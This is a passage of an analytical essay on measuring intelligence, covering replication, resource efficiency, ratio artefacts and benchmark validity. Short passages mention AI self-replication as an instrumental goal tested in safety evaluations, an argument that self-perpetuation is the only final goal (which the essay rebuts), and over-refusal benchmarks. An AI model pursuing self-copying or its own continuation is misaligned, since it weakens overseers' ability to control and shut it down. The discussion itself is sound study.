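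Mules are almost always sterile, but they can learn routes and remember which gate leads to food. Alan Turing, whose theory of computing machines von Neumann built on, had no children, yet nobody hesitates to call him more intelligent than a typical father of six. If replication were an important part of intelligence, his having no children would give us some reason to hesitate.

Turing's ideas have spread to every computer scientist in the world, and someone might count this as self-replication. Hutter similarly says that the spread of ideas has largely replaced genetic evolution in humans. But other people are copying the ideas, not Turing. A catchy jingle also spreads very well, and nobody would call its composer more intelligent than Turing for that reason.

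### A part, a cause or a goal

If replication were part of intelligence, losing it would make a system less intelligent. A vasectomy ends a man's ability to have children but doesn't change his intelligence. Similarly, copy protection would prevent a computer program from replicating, but wouldn't make it less intelligent.

Replication is much more plausible as a cause of intelligence, but a cause need not be a part. Organisms with slightly better brains sometimes left more descendants, and over millions of generations this produced crows and people. Replication has this effect only in some conditions. Bacteria have replicated for billions of years without evolving brains. Brains use a lot of energy, and Bruiger argues that stable surroundings favour fixed, automatic behaviour, while unstable ones can favour general intelligence.

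Replication can also be a goal. Hutter expects AIXI, the ideal agent in his theory, would copy itself if it believed the copies would serve its goals, which would make replication an instrumental goal like acquiring energy. In safety evaluations that test whether an AI model can copy itself, replication is a task of this kind. Success may then take a lot of intelligence, but it counts as completing a goal, so replication doesn't need a separate place on the list.

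The writer Jamie Freestone thinks this is the wrong way round. He argues that self-perpetuation is the only final goal, because anything that fails to keep itself going will disappear before it can do anything else. In the long run, he says, competence is self-perpetuation. He admits that this is a tautology, but finds it hard to deny.

Existence is a precondition for acting, but that doesn't make it a goal, just as a chess player's need to breathe doesn't make breathing the goal of chess. A system also needs to last only as long as its task. A program that deletes itself after proving a theorem is no less competent at proving it.

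### Problems with counting copies

Replication looks by far the easiest of the four aspects to measure. *E. coli* bacteria in a warm, rich broth can double about every 20 minutes, so one cell could become 262,144 in six hours. Two laboratory workers who count the cells will get similar answers, and will agree more closely than two judges of a research proposal. But a consistent count isn't necessarily a valid measure of intelligence.

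The rate of copying isn't a very good measure even of the bacterium, because it also depends on the surroundings. A bacterium moved to pure water stops dividing. Von Neumann's machine likewise makes no copies in an empty reservoir, and he noted that the list of elementary parts can be as short as we like if each part does more. If the reservoir contained half-built machines, a replicator would only have to join two halves together. A fast rate can therefore mean either that the replicator is good at copying itself or that its surroundings supply most of what it would otherwise have to build. Testing every system in the same environment wouldn't solve this, because no single environment suits a bacterium, a computer virus and a person.

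Measuring self-replication also requires deciding what counts as a copy. Knierim and colleagues' detector runs a program through five rounds of copying in several parallel trials and scores it from 0 to 64 by how many bytes stay the same. They counted any program scoring at least 48 as a replicator, rather than requiring 64, because some replicators do not copy unimportant bytes. They call this threshold "somewhat arbitrary", though any threshold above about 20 gave similar results. One program passes with 56 bytes unchanged, but its copying instructions shift two places along the string with each copy until they are destroyed and the program stops replicating.

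The choice of standard matters more for people, because a child gets only half of each parent's genes. A mother of five has made no copies of herself by a strict standard but five by a looser one. The biologist Richard Dawkins, who introduced the term "replicator", held that organisms like us are not replicators at all.

Even biologists don't simply count offspring. In an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon, one organism has two offspring every year and another alternates between one and three, so both average two. If each generation lives for one year and the offspring follow the same pattern, after ten generations the first has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 descendants and the second has 3⁵ = 243.

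For some organisms it isn't clear what counts as an offspring. A grove of aspen trees can grow from one set of roots, so a new trunk might be an offspring or another part of the same tree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fitness describes two proposals for avoiding this problem. Frédéric Bouchard would measure how likely a lineage is to persist for a given time, with reproduction as only one way of persisting. Leigh Van Valen would measure how much energy a community of organisms controls, but his measure doesn't easily explain cases in which organisms improve by using energy more efficiently.

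## Using resources efficiently

Suppose two programs prove the same theorem, one in a second on a phone and the other in a month in a data centre. A test that measures only whether programs achieve their goals would give both the same mark. The first program used its resources better, but people disagree about whether this makes it more intelligent.

Several definitions imply that using resources efficiently is part of intelligence. Kurzweil and Wang both include limited resources in theirs, and the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon asked for suitable behaviour "within some limits of speed and complexity". Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring intelligence by dividing a system's optimisation power, meaning how small a target it hits, by the resources it uses. Legg and Hutter disagree, calling resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong".

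### Brute force with unlimited computing

The best example in favour of counting resources is brute-force search, which tries every possibility and keeps the best. A limited version of AIXI, Legg and Hutter's ideal agent, works this way. Goertzel (2021) explains in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* that before every action, this version searches all programs up to a certain length and running time for the one with the highest expected reward. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs of exactly 100 bits, which is only enough space to store a twelve-letter word. A computer checking a billion of these programs per second would need 40 trillion years to choose one action.

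On a computer with unlimited speed, an exhaustive search would finish instantly and choose excellent actions almost everywhere, yet the method takes no insight. If one chess program finds the best move by examining a few thousand positions and another finds it by examining every possible game, we can't tell from their moves alone which is cleverer. Someone who thinks intelligence is the ability to find good answers *without* trying everything will want to count how many possibilities each program examines.

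Legg and Hutter reply that if limits on computing are an unavoidable part of reality, every real system already has them, so a definition of intelligence needn't mention them. Brute-force search gets almost nothing done in the real world, and a test of results would show this without dividing by the resources used. But if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to say that the amazing machines built with it were not intelligent. Legg and Hutter add that we don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person because its brain is smaller.

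The second part is convincing. A reader of Yudkowsky's post gave a similar example, in which a supercomputer thinks at a third-grade level and a phone thinks at a second-grade level using a thousandth of the resources. If we divide grade level by resources used, the phone comes out 667 times as intelligent as the supercomputer. But nearly everyone would say that the supercomputer is more intelligent and the phone more efficient.

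The first part is weaker because, although all real systems have limits, those limits differ. If one program runs on four chips and another on ten thousand, a tester who compares only their results is partly measuring the difference in hardware. She needs to know what resources each system used, even if her definition of intelligence doesn't mention them.

The unlimited search would be extremely capable and extremely inefficient, and there is no need to combine the two into one verdict. Legg and Hutter come close to accepting this. They say a key goal of AI is to find algorithms that achieve the most intelligence per unit of computation, which only makes sense if intelligence and efficiency are different things. They also point out that universal intelligence already covers one kind of efficiency. An agent that needs a lot of experience to learn a task scores lower because it misses rewards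 in the meantime, but the formula doesn't lower an agent's score for using more computation.

### Goertzel's measure

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, changed Legg and Hutter's formula so that computation is no longer free. In his version the tester chooses how much each environment and each goal counts, and then divides the agent's achievement by the resources it spends. He calls the result efficient pragmatic general intelligence. In a slightly simplified form, it is

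Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V × η(Q) / Q

where ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ, γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment, V is how much of the goal the agent can expect to achieve, and η(Q) is the probability that it uses Q units of resources. The sum runs over every environment, goal and value of Q. The full formula also excludes periods that make no sense for a goal, as it would if someone judged a chess game after one move.

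For example, suppose there is only one environment and one goal, and an agent achieves 0.8 on average. Half the time it uses 10 units of resources, and half the time it uses 40. Its score is

0.8 × (0.5/10 + 0.5/40) = 0.05

A second agent also achieves 0.8 but always uses 25 units, so it scores 0.8/25 = 0.032. Both agents use 25 units on average, but the erratic one gets a much higher score because the formula averages 1/Q instead of Q. There seems to be no good reason to favor the erratic agent.

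More seriously, the formula can give higher scores to agents that barely try. On yes-or-no questions, an agent that guesses is right half the time. If guessing uses 1 unit of resources, the agent scores 0.5. An agent that thinks carefully and is always right, but uses 10 units, scores 0.1, so by this measure the guesser is five times as intelligent.

Goertzel's measure takes as given the weights, the sensible periods for each goal, and an exchange rate between resources. He merges time, memory and energy into one number, Q, "for simplicity" without setting a rate. Whether anyone can compute the measure depends mainly on the weights. If the tester uses Legg and Hutter's weights, she needs Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can calculate for every case. If she picks twenty environments and weights them herself, she can measure everything in the formula, but the result depends on her choices.

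Goertzel also suggests an alternative that keeps time, memory and energy separate and treats saving each one as its own goal. The formula measures only skill at achieving goals, and he doesn't think either version covers all of intelligence. In his view, intelligence is open-ended, and no number or list of numbers captures it.

### Chollet's measure

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The resource he cares about is information. Schematically, each task contributes

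skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

and the measure averages this over a range of tasks. Skill is how well the system ends up doing the task. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system practised, and it is zero if the practice already revealed the whole solution. Prior knowledge is how much of the solution the system had at the start, and experience is how much relevant information it received while learning.

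Suppose two learners reach a skill of 0.9 at a game whose generalisation difficulty is 0.5, and both start with prior knowledge of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.2 and the second needs 0.8. The first learner's score is 0.45/0.3 = 1.5 and the second's is 0.45/0.9 = 0.5, so the first is three times as intelligent by this measure, although they now play equally well.

Blockhead, with its gigantic table of replies, scores very badly on Chollet's measure because all its answers are prior knowledge. Unlimited brute-force search scores very well because it starts with almost no knowledge and makes excellent use of a little experience, and Chollet's formula doesn't count computation. The same search scores terribly on Goertzel's measure. The two best-known efficiency measures therefore give opposite results for brute-force search, the example that most clearly motivates counting resources.

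Chollet's measure fixes the range of tasks, their weights and the skill level to reach. It defines the other quantities using the lengths of shortest programs. Prior knowledge, for instance, is roughly how much shorter the solution program can be if it can use the learner's starting state. Nobody can compute these lengths exactly, and for a language model even a rough estimate would depend on what was in its training text.

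*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, treats the proposal as a good step but not a complete definition. One speaker doubts that our "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to learning efficiently, though he finds it hard to deny that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence. His doubt seems right, because a retired doctor who learns new skills slowly may still make brilliant diagnoses, and it would be strange to deny that these are evidence of her intelligence.

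Chollet's practical substitute for the formula is ARC, a set of puzzles that use only basic notions nearly everyone has, such as objects and counting. This keeps prior knowledge roughly equal without calculating it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

The nonprofit ARC Prize runs the tests. Its newest version, ARC-AGI-3, measures experience directly by counting every action a system takes as it explores a simple game without instructions. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.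 By this measure, Astra learns these games more efficiently than people do.

### How the choice of resource changes the ranking

Astra's lead is in actions, which doesn't guarantee a lead in other resources. Here are two imaginary systems that attempted the same 100 tasks.

| System | Tasks solved | Money | Energy | Tasks per dollar | Tasks per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | $900 | 10 kWh | 0.1 | 9 |
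| Y | 60 | $120 | 30 kWh | 0.5 | 2 |

Y is five times as efficient as X per dollar, but X is four and a half times as efficient as Y per kilowatt-hour. This could easily happen if X ran on expensive new chips and Y on cheap old ones.

We could try to combine the two costs by adding a charge for each kilowatt-hour to the money spent. X and Y have the same total cost if the charge is about $20.57, and X is cheaper if it is higher. Electricity costs something like $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, far below that level, so Y is cheaper at market prices. But someone worried about an energy shortage or the climate may think the market price is too low, and the ranking then depends on how much they would charge.

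Some comparisons do not need an exchange rate. If a system Z solved 50 tasks for $200 and 40 kWh, Y would beat it on every count. Economists say that Y dominates Z. Neither X nor Y dominates the other, because X solves more tasks and uses less energy but costs more money. Goertzel's alternative amounts to removing the systems that are worse in every way and leaving the rest unranked.

Each resource also raises its own problem. For time, it matters whether we count elapsed hours or total hours of work. Ten copies of a program that run for one hour use as much computation as one copy that runs for ten, but they finish nine hours sooner. Data is much easier to get for some tasks than for others. A program that learns to recognise cats can be trained on another million photographs, but a doctor who is testing a treatment can't try it on another million patients. Prices change for reasons unrelated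 to the system. If the price of everything Y uses doubled, Y would solve half as many tasks per dollar, even though Y itself hadn't changed.

These choices are especially important when comparing people with machines. ARC Prize paid its human players $115 for a 90-minute session in which they attempted about nine games, or $12.78 per game before bonuses. It also calculated the price of the energy their brains used. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so a session takes 0.03 kWh, which would cost 0.6 cents as electricity, or 0.067 cents per game. The pay is about 19,000 times the cost of the energy. ARC Prize considers the energy figure closer to what we measure for AI, since most of the pay is for the players' time and willingness to take part. But the price of running an AI model covers much more than electricity, including chips, buildings and the developer's profit, so a fair comparison would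 use either energy or full prices for both people and AI.

The resources used before a test are the hardest to account for. A person can learn a new game in minutes partly because evolution shaped animal brains over hundreds of millions of years, and partly because she has been learning since birth. A language model can do so partly because its developers spent a great deal of money on training it. If we count only the resources used during the test, we leave out everything that prepared the person and the model for it.

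Including past resources creates a different problem, because somebody has to decide how to divide them up. Suppose training a model costs $100 million and each answer costs another cent. If people ask it a billion questions, each answer costs 11 cents. If they ask only a million, each answer costs about $100, so the same model would be roughly 900 times less efficient only because people asked it fewer questions. For evolution, it isn't clear what we would divide by. All humans share the resources evolution used, so these cancel out when we compare two people, but not when we compare a person with a machine. People also wrote the model's training text, so perhaps we should count part of evolution's resources toward the model too.

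Chollet's measure accounts for the knowledge a system starts with but ignores the resources used to produce that knowledge. This makes sense for measuring how well the system learns, but less so for deciding whether to build another one.

### Intelligence per watt

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) measured how efficiently language models run on laptops and similar machines. Its measure is the share of questions a model answers successfully divided by the average power it draws. The study used more than a million questions, about half of them from real conversations with a chatbot. Success meant a correct answer on exam-style questions and, in conversations, a reply that another language model judged at least as good as a leading model's.

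They compared the best combination of small model and local hardware in each year.

| Year | Success rate | Success per watt |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 23.2% | 0.00079 |
| 2024 | 48.7% | 0.00180 |
| 2025 | 71.3% | 0.00418 |

Success per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years. The figures imply that the power draw fell from about 293 watts to 171, a factor of 1.7, while the success rate rose by a factor of 3.1. So most of the gain came from models answering more questions correctly.

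But a watt is a rate of using energy, not an amount. If two models answer equally well and each draws 100 watts, they have the same success per watt, even if one runs for a second and the other runs for an hour and uses 3,600 times as much energy. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues divided by the total energy used per question, in joules, the gain was 18-fold. The models' contribution was still about 3.1, while the hardware's rose from 1.7 to 5.9 because new chips also finish sooner. Better models therefore contributed more than better chips to the gain per watt, but less to the gain per joule.

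Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that systems ranked in the same order on all their measures, so the reversal between X and Y did not happen here, but the size of the gaps changed a lot. One specialised data-centre chip was up to 1.78 times as efficient as an Apple computer per watt, but 6.5 to 7.4 times as efficient per joule. Efficiency also depends on how busy the machine is. A data-centre chip gets 11 to 20 times as much success per joule when it answers 64 questions at once as when it answers them one at a time, so a model becomes more efficient when other people are using it too.

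These numbers are useful to someone who wants to run a model on a laptop, which is the measure's purpose, but less useful for measuring intelligence. The success rate can't rise above 100%, so once models answer nearly every question correctly, further gains can come only from using less power, and the ratio would mostly measure hardware.

Some researchers look to physics for a more fundamental measure of resource use. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of energy at room temperature. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) combines this limit with a definition of intelligence as adaptation with limited resources to derive bounds on how much intelligence a given amount of power can produce.

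Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, extends Landauer's principle from heat to other conserved quantities, such as angular momentum. He defines intelligence as

goal-directed work / information irreversibly processed

with the information in nats, a unit of about 1.44 bits. If two agents each do 100 joules of goal-directed work and one irreversibly processes 50 nats while the other processes 200, they score 2 and 0.5 joules per nat. The work includes changes further away that the agent sets off, such as when it flips a switch that starts a large machine. To avoid giving the agent credit for things that would have happened anyway, Fagan subtracts what would have happened if it had been passive.

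In principle, this would let us compare a brain with a chip regardless of prices or electricity bills. But the top of the fraction is a problem, because a worker who presses a button to open a dam can set off hundreds of billions of joules of goal-directed work, while a mathematician who writes down a proof does almost none. Fagan filters out effects unrelated to the goal, but if the goal is to release the water, all of that work counts. The measure seems fair only between agents with the same goal, and someone still has to choose that goal. The result also depends on where we draw the agent's boundary. Fagan's rule is to choose the smallest boundary that makes the agent most efficient, but this may not match what we ordinarily think of as one person or one machine.

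### Ratios, curves and fixed budgets

Dividing by a resource may be wrong even when everyone agrees on which resource to use. In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, the economist Robin Hanson objected that simply dividing by resources makes little sense. He recommended a production function, which describes how a system's output depends on its various inputs and so shows how much the output rises when a single input increases. Yudkowsky replied that this requires measuring output, which is hard when the output is a hypothesis or a drug design. Economists can often rely on market prices, but an AI has to work out for itself what things are worth. Hanson answered that a production function is still much closer to reality than a ratio, and that without prices it is even harder to add up "resources" into one number to divide by.

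Yudkowsky is right that output is hard to measure, but that is equally a problem for his own ratio. Results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles from before the interactive games, support Hanson's objection. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that solves 13.33% of the public puzzles and costs $0.000035 per puzzle attempted. The 2025 ARC Prize winner solved 24% of a private set at $0.20 per puzzle attempted. The first program solves about 3,800 puzzles per dollar and the second 1.2, so the ratio rates the first more than 3,000 times better. But someone who needs a hard puzzle solved would choose the second, because spending more on the first would not raise its score from 13% to 24% unless it could make good use of the extra computing.

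A curve of performance against cost preserves information that a ratio of the two loses. Suppose system A solves 40% of tasks at $1 each and 50% at $100 each, while B solves 20% at $1 and 90% at $100. A is better on a small budget and B on a large one. A's ratio would fall from 40 points per dollar at the lower price to 0.5 at the higher one, an 80-fold drop, even though A solves more tasks at the higher price. Legg and Hutter describe a proposal by W. D. Smith that avoids this problem by defining an agent's intelligence as its total score as a function of time. However, curves that cross, like those of A and B, don't give an overall ranking.

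ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task for this reason, and connects the points for each model at different levels of reasoning. The curves typically flatten, because each extra dollar spent on reasoning raises the score less than the one before. ARC Prize also states there that true intelligence means solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources". This agrees with Yudkowsky's position, but people on the other side of the dispute can use the graph equally well.

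Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 don't follow the usual pattern. With ARC Prize's standard software, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort, but the cost of the whole test fell from $38,166 to $26,098. Maximum effort was probably cheaper because a model that works out the rules of a game sooner needs fewer turns. With software that let Astra keep its earlier reasoning, it scored 99.9% for $18,817 at high effort and 98.6% for $17,332 at maximum effort. The maximum-effort run has the better ratio of score to cost, but a person who wants every game solved would pay the extra $1,485 for high effort.

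The other way to avoid dividing is to give everyone the same budget and compare only the scores. IQ tests do something similar when they set a time limit and ban calculators. ARC Prize's annual competition gives every entry the same hardware budget. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 using four modest graphics chips for twelve hours, without internet access. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry reached 91.25% on the private puzzles, up from 24.03% the year before.

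A fixed budget makes the comparison much fairer. It also largely satisfies Legg and Hutter, because the test sets the limit and the definition doesn't have to mention it. But the choice of budget affects who wins, as it does with A and B, and the test rewards skill at fitting within that budget. Frieder had to shrink a language model with 176 billion parameters until it could run on the permitted chips, an achievement that belongs to the engineer rather than the model. The twelve hours also excluded the model's original training, so the comparison still ignored the resources used for it.

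## Separability: when two aspects can be measured apart

In the last section's example, system X solved 90 tasks with 10 kWh, or 9 tasks per kWh. If it had solved only 45 with the same energy, its efficiency would have halved too. A better test couldn't have prevented this, because the number of tasks solved is part of the efficiency score. Two aspects can also rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to their definitions, and then a tester has a much better chance of measuring them separately.

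### Three kinds of dependence

Sometimes one thing is defined in terms of another. A car's average speed is distance divided by time, so you need to know the distance to work out the speed.

Two things can be measured separately even when one causes the other. Regular exercise lowers a person's resting heart rate, but a doctor can take the hours of exercise from a diary and count the heartbeats with a watch, and neither measurement uses the other. She needs both measurements to discover the effect.

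Sometimes two traits correlate only because of the group tested. Schoolchildren with bigger feet know more words because they are older, so the correlation would mostly disappear among children of the same age.

Only dependence by definition rules out separate measurement in principle. With the other two kinds, an exception is always possible, such as an adult with small feet and a large vocabulary. A tester may never meet such a case, but she could recognise one. Even dependence by definition can be one-sided. For example, a tester can count completed tasks without measuring energy use, but she can't calculate efficiency without counting tasks.

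Language models that do well on one task tend to do well on others. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, compared the results of 4,395 models on 19 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.64 between tasks. The highest was 0.93, between two tasks that both involve recalling facts from a list of objects. The lowest was 0.11, between a task about sports and a puzzle about who is lying. Kearns then predicted each model's scores from its number of parameters and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average fell to 0.48, so model size explains part of the correlation, much as age helps explain the correlation between foot size and vocabulary. The rest could come from other shared causes, such as the amount of training data, or from skills that the tasks have in common.

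### The four aspects in pairs

Four aspects make six pairs.

| Pair | Does one definition contain the other? | How one might affect the other |
|---|---|---|
| Completing goals, efficiency | Yes, completed goals are the top of the ratio | A frugal system can afford more attempts |
| Completing goals, creating goals | Often, because testers judge goals by what completing them achieves | Experience shows which goals are feasible |
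| Completing goals, replication | Only if copying is one of the test's goals | Problem-solving skill can help a system copy itself |
| Creating goals, replication | No | Selection spreads goals that lead to more copies |
| Creating goals, efficiency | Only if the efficiency score counts created goals | Cheap thinking lets a system consider more ideas |
| Replication, efficiency | Only if the efficiency score counts copies | A cheap copier makes more copies from the same supplies |

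Creating goals and replication are the easiest pair to separate. A bacterium copies itself without deciding what to pursue, and Herbert Simon found his research problem in Milwaukee by a process that involved no replication. Replication and efficiency are nearly as easy to separate, since von Neumann's machine can copy itself but needs 63 billion steps.

Replication is one part of completing goals, since copying itself is one of the goals a system can complete. Suppose a test has ten tasks, one of which is to make a working copy of yourself. Two systems each complete six of the other nine tasks, but only one can copy itself, so they score 7 and 6 on the full test and tie at 6 if the tester removes the copying task.

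This only works if she decides beforehand which goals belong in which test. Goertzel suggests that an organism's goals might include joy, growth, choice, survival and the discovery of new things. A test of goal completion that used this whole list would include survival, which is closely related to replication, and discovery, which is closely related to problem finding. We would then learn very little from a correlation between this test and a test of replication or problem finding.

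Completing and creating goals are harder to separate. The robot that favours learning progress, for example, scores its goals by how much its own success rate improves. If it has a clumsy arm, stacking four blocks may score poorly, even though it would be an excellent goal for a robot with a better arm. A tester can reduce this problem by having the same third system attempt every system's goals, so that differences in results come mainly from the goals. Jaffe and Sherburn did this for experiments by having one fixed model write all the code. The method still favours goals that suit the third system.

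### The ratio problem

Completing goals and efficiency remain the hardest pair to separate. Here are four imaginary systems.

| System | Tasks solved | Cost | Tasks per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | $10 | 1 |
| B | 10 | $100 | 0.1 |
| C | 100 | $10 | 10 |
| D | 100 | $100 | 1 |

Performance and cost are unrelated here, because each level of performance occurs once with each cost. But C and D are more efficient on average than A and B. The logarithms of performance and efficiency correlate at 0.71.

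The same thing happens with any number of systems. Let p be the logarithm of performance and c the logarithm of cost. Dividing becomes subtracting, so the logarithm of efficiency is p − c. Suppose p and c are independent and each has variance s². Then p − c has variance 2s², and its covariance with p is s². The correlation is

s² / (s × √2 s) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71

Someone who didn't know this might see a correlation of 0.71 and conclude that capable systems are naturally thrifty.

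The statistician Karl Pearson described a closely related problem in 1897. *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* (Tu, 2016) explains that Pearson showed that if three unrelated quantities x, y and z have the same spread relative to their averages, x/z and y/z correlate at about 0.5. *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates* retells his illustration. A biologist divides the lengths of thigh bones and shin bones by the length of an upper-arm bone, and expects a high correlation to confirm that the bones in each group came from the same skeleton. But the ratios would correlate even if someone had secretly shuffled the bones. In the same way, maths problems solved per dollar could correlate with translations per dollar because some systems are cheaper than others, even if skill at maths had nothing to do with skill at translation.

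So it is a mistake to compare such correlations with zero. Tu gives a medical example in which surgeons treated 47 cases of gum disease to make the pockets around the teeth shallower. If the percentage reduction had nothing to do with initial depth, the expected correlation between the two would have been 0.63. The observed correlation was 0.354, which is significantly lower, so deeper pockets improved by a smaller percentage. Comparing 0.354 with zero would have suggested that they improved by a larger one.

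The right comparison for efficiency also depends on the data. If p and c have equal variance and correlate at r, then performance and efficiency correlate at √((1 − r)/2). This is 0.71 when r is 0, but only 0.32 when r is 0.8, as it might be if better results usually take more resources. *Recovery after stroke* gives a general formula that also allows for unequal variances. When p and c are unrelated, the correlation is 0.95 if p has three times the standard deviation of c, and 0.32 if c has three times that of p.

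Chong, Wang and Stinear (2023), in *Proportional Recovery After Stroke*, object that a shared term isn't enough to make a correlation spurious. We could equally write performance as efficiency multiplied by cost, so that performance contains efficiency, and the correlation would stay the same. They are right that the correlation is real, and in the table the systems that solve more tasks also use money better on average. But this isn't evidence that a single underlying ability both raises performance and lowers cost, because the same correlation appears when performance and cost are unrelated.

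Chong and colleagues accept that measurement errors can inflate the correlation, though they think the effect is usually negligible. For instance, a system that guesses ten answers correctly by luck gets a better score for both performance and efficiency. A tester can avoid this by measuring performance on half the tasks and efficiency on the other half. But real performance would still be part of both scores, so it is simpler to correlate performance with cost instead of with the efficiency ratio.

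Calculating two measures from the same numbers doesn't always cause this problem. Goertzel uses entropy to define an agent's breadth as how evenly its success is spread over different situations. With four tasks of equal weight and cost, an agent that scores 0.1 on every task has a breadth of 2 bits, and so does one that scores 0.9 on every task. An agent that scores 0.9 on one task and 0 on the others has a breadth of 0 bits. Multiplying all the scores by the same factor leaves breadth unchanged, so Goertzel can call it "largely orthogonal" to the level of ability. It is only largely orthogonal because an agent with perfect scores on every task must have the maximum breadth.

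### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

Two tests can also correlate because they use the same method. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix to check for this. The researcher measures every aspect by every method and puts all the correlations in one table.

Suppose a tester measures the ability to complete goals and the ability to create them, each with a multiple-choice test and an essay that a judge marks. She could test creating goals by multiple choice, for example, by asking which of several research questions is most worth pursuing. She might get these results.

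| | Completing, choice | Creating, choice | Completing, essay | Creating, essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing, choice | 0.95 | | | |
| Creating, choice | 0.60 | 0.95 | | |
| Completing, essay | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.95 | |
| Creating, essay | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The values of 0.95 show how closely each test's results agree when she repeats it. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) lists Campbell and Fiske's rules for interpreting the other values. Tests of the same aspect by different methods should correlate, and more strongly than tests that share neither aspect nor method. The table meets both conditions, since 0.35 is higher than 0. Tests of the same aspect by different methods should also correlate more strongly than tests of different aspects by the same method, but the table fails this condition because 0.35 is lower than 0.60.

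In the simplest model, each score is the sum of an aspect, a method effect and chance, all unrelated to one another. The correlation between two tests is then the proportion of variance they share. The aspect accounts for 35% of the variance in each score, the method for 60% and chance for 5%. The method effect may arise because the judge likes confident writing, so a system that writes confidently does well on both essays.

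The zeros rule out another explanation for the 0.60, which is that systems good at completing goals are also good at creating them. If that were true, scores for completing goals by multiple choice would correlate with scores for creating goals by essay, and they don't. If the zeros had been 0.30 instead, the tester would have some reason to suspect that the aspects themselves are closely related.

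Some real matrices look much better than this one. *EviDial* (2026), a study of automated depression assessment, compared nine symptoms under five protocols. The average correlation was 0.738 for the same symptom under different protocols and 0.309 for different symptoms under the same protocol. *EviDial* cautions that these figures don't independently confirm construct validity. The two averages also varied a lot between samples. They were 0.84 and 0.51 for Chinese-language cases, and 0.55 and 0.05 for English-language cases.

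Low correlations between aspects mean little if tests of the same aspect don't correlate either. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compared two automatic ways of building psychological profiles. Their scores for the same trait had an average correlation of only 0.06, about as weak as the correlation between their scores for different traits. The paper takes the low correlations between different traits as a sign that neither method confuses them, but random scores would also produce low correlations without distinguishing the traits.

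### Jingle and jangle

Names can mislead people about which tests measure the same thing. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two things are the same because they have the same name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that they are different because they have different names.

*BenchBrowser* (2026), a tool for searching the questions in AI benchmarks, turns up an example of jingle. Under "solving puzzles", a question from one benchmark lists objects on a desk, including a purple puzzle, and asks how many of those to the right of a pencil are not gold. In a question from another, a beginner asks for help with a crossword. A model could easily be good at one and bad at the other. "Efficiency" carries the same risk, since a system can be efficient per dollar but not per kilowatt-hour.

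Jangle is harder to notice because separate names make a list of aspects look richer. Kearns describes how it would show up in test results. If scores on one maths benchmark predict scores on another no better than they predict scores on geography trivia, we have no evidence of a specifically mathematical ability, and the benchmarks might only be measuring how good models are at benchmarks in general.

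### Discriminant validity in tests of language models

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for both problems by running 53 language models, ranging from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, on 56 benchmarks. They labelled each benchmark with a concept, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias, based mostly on what its creators said it measures. They dropped four benchmarks that barely distinguished between the models and four on which the required answer format distorted the rankings. Then they checked whether, among the remaining 48, benchmarks with the same label ranked the models more similarly than benchmarks with different labels.

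Reasoning and knowledge failed this check. A reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark often agreed as well as two benchmarks with the same label. Desai and colleagues also predicted whether each model would answer each question correctly, first using one ability score per model for a pair of benchmarks and then using a separate score for each benchmark. They measured accuracy as the chance that the predictions ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Separate scores raised this chance by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, less than the 0.016 gain for two reasoning benchmarks.

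This looks like jangle, but it might only be true of the models tested. Desai and colleagues didn't control for general ability, and a model with more parameters and more training data will often be better at both reasoning and knowledge. Someone could still build a model that reasons well but knows very little. The result does show that we shouldn't assume a developer's separate scores for reasoning and knowledge are independent.

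Refusal and over-refusal did better. Refusal benchmarks check whether a model turns down harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks check whether it turns down harmless ones. Separate scores improved predictions by 0.062 for pairs with one benchmark of each kind, compared with 0.021 within refusal and 0.010 within over-refusal. But models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so a single tendency to refuse could produce both results. Some of the improvement may also arise because the single-score method can't represent two benchmarks that rank models in opposite orders. The two tests are still useful together, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on refusal and very badly on over-refusal.

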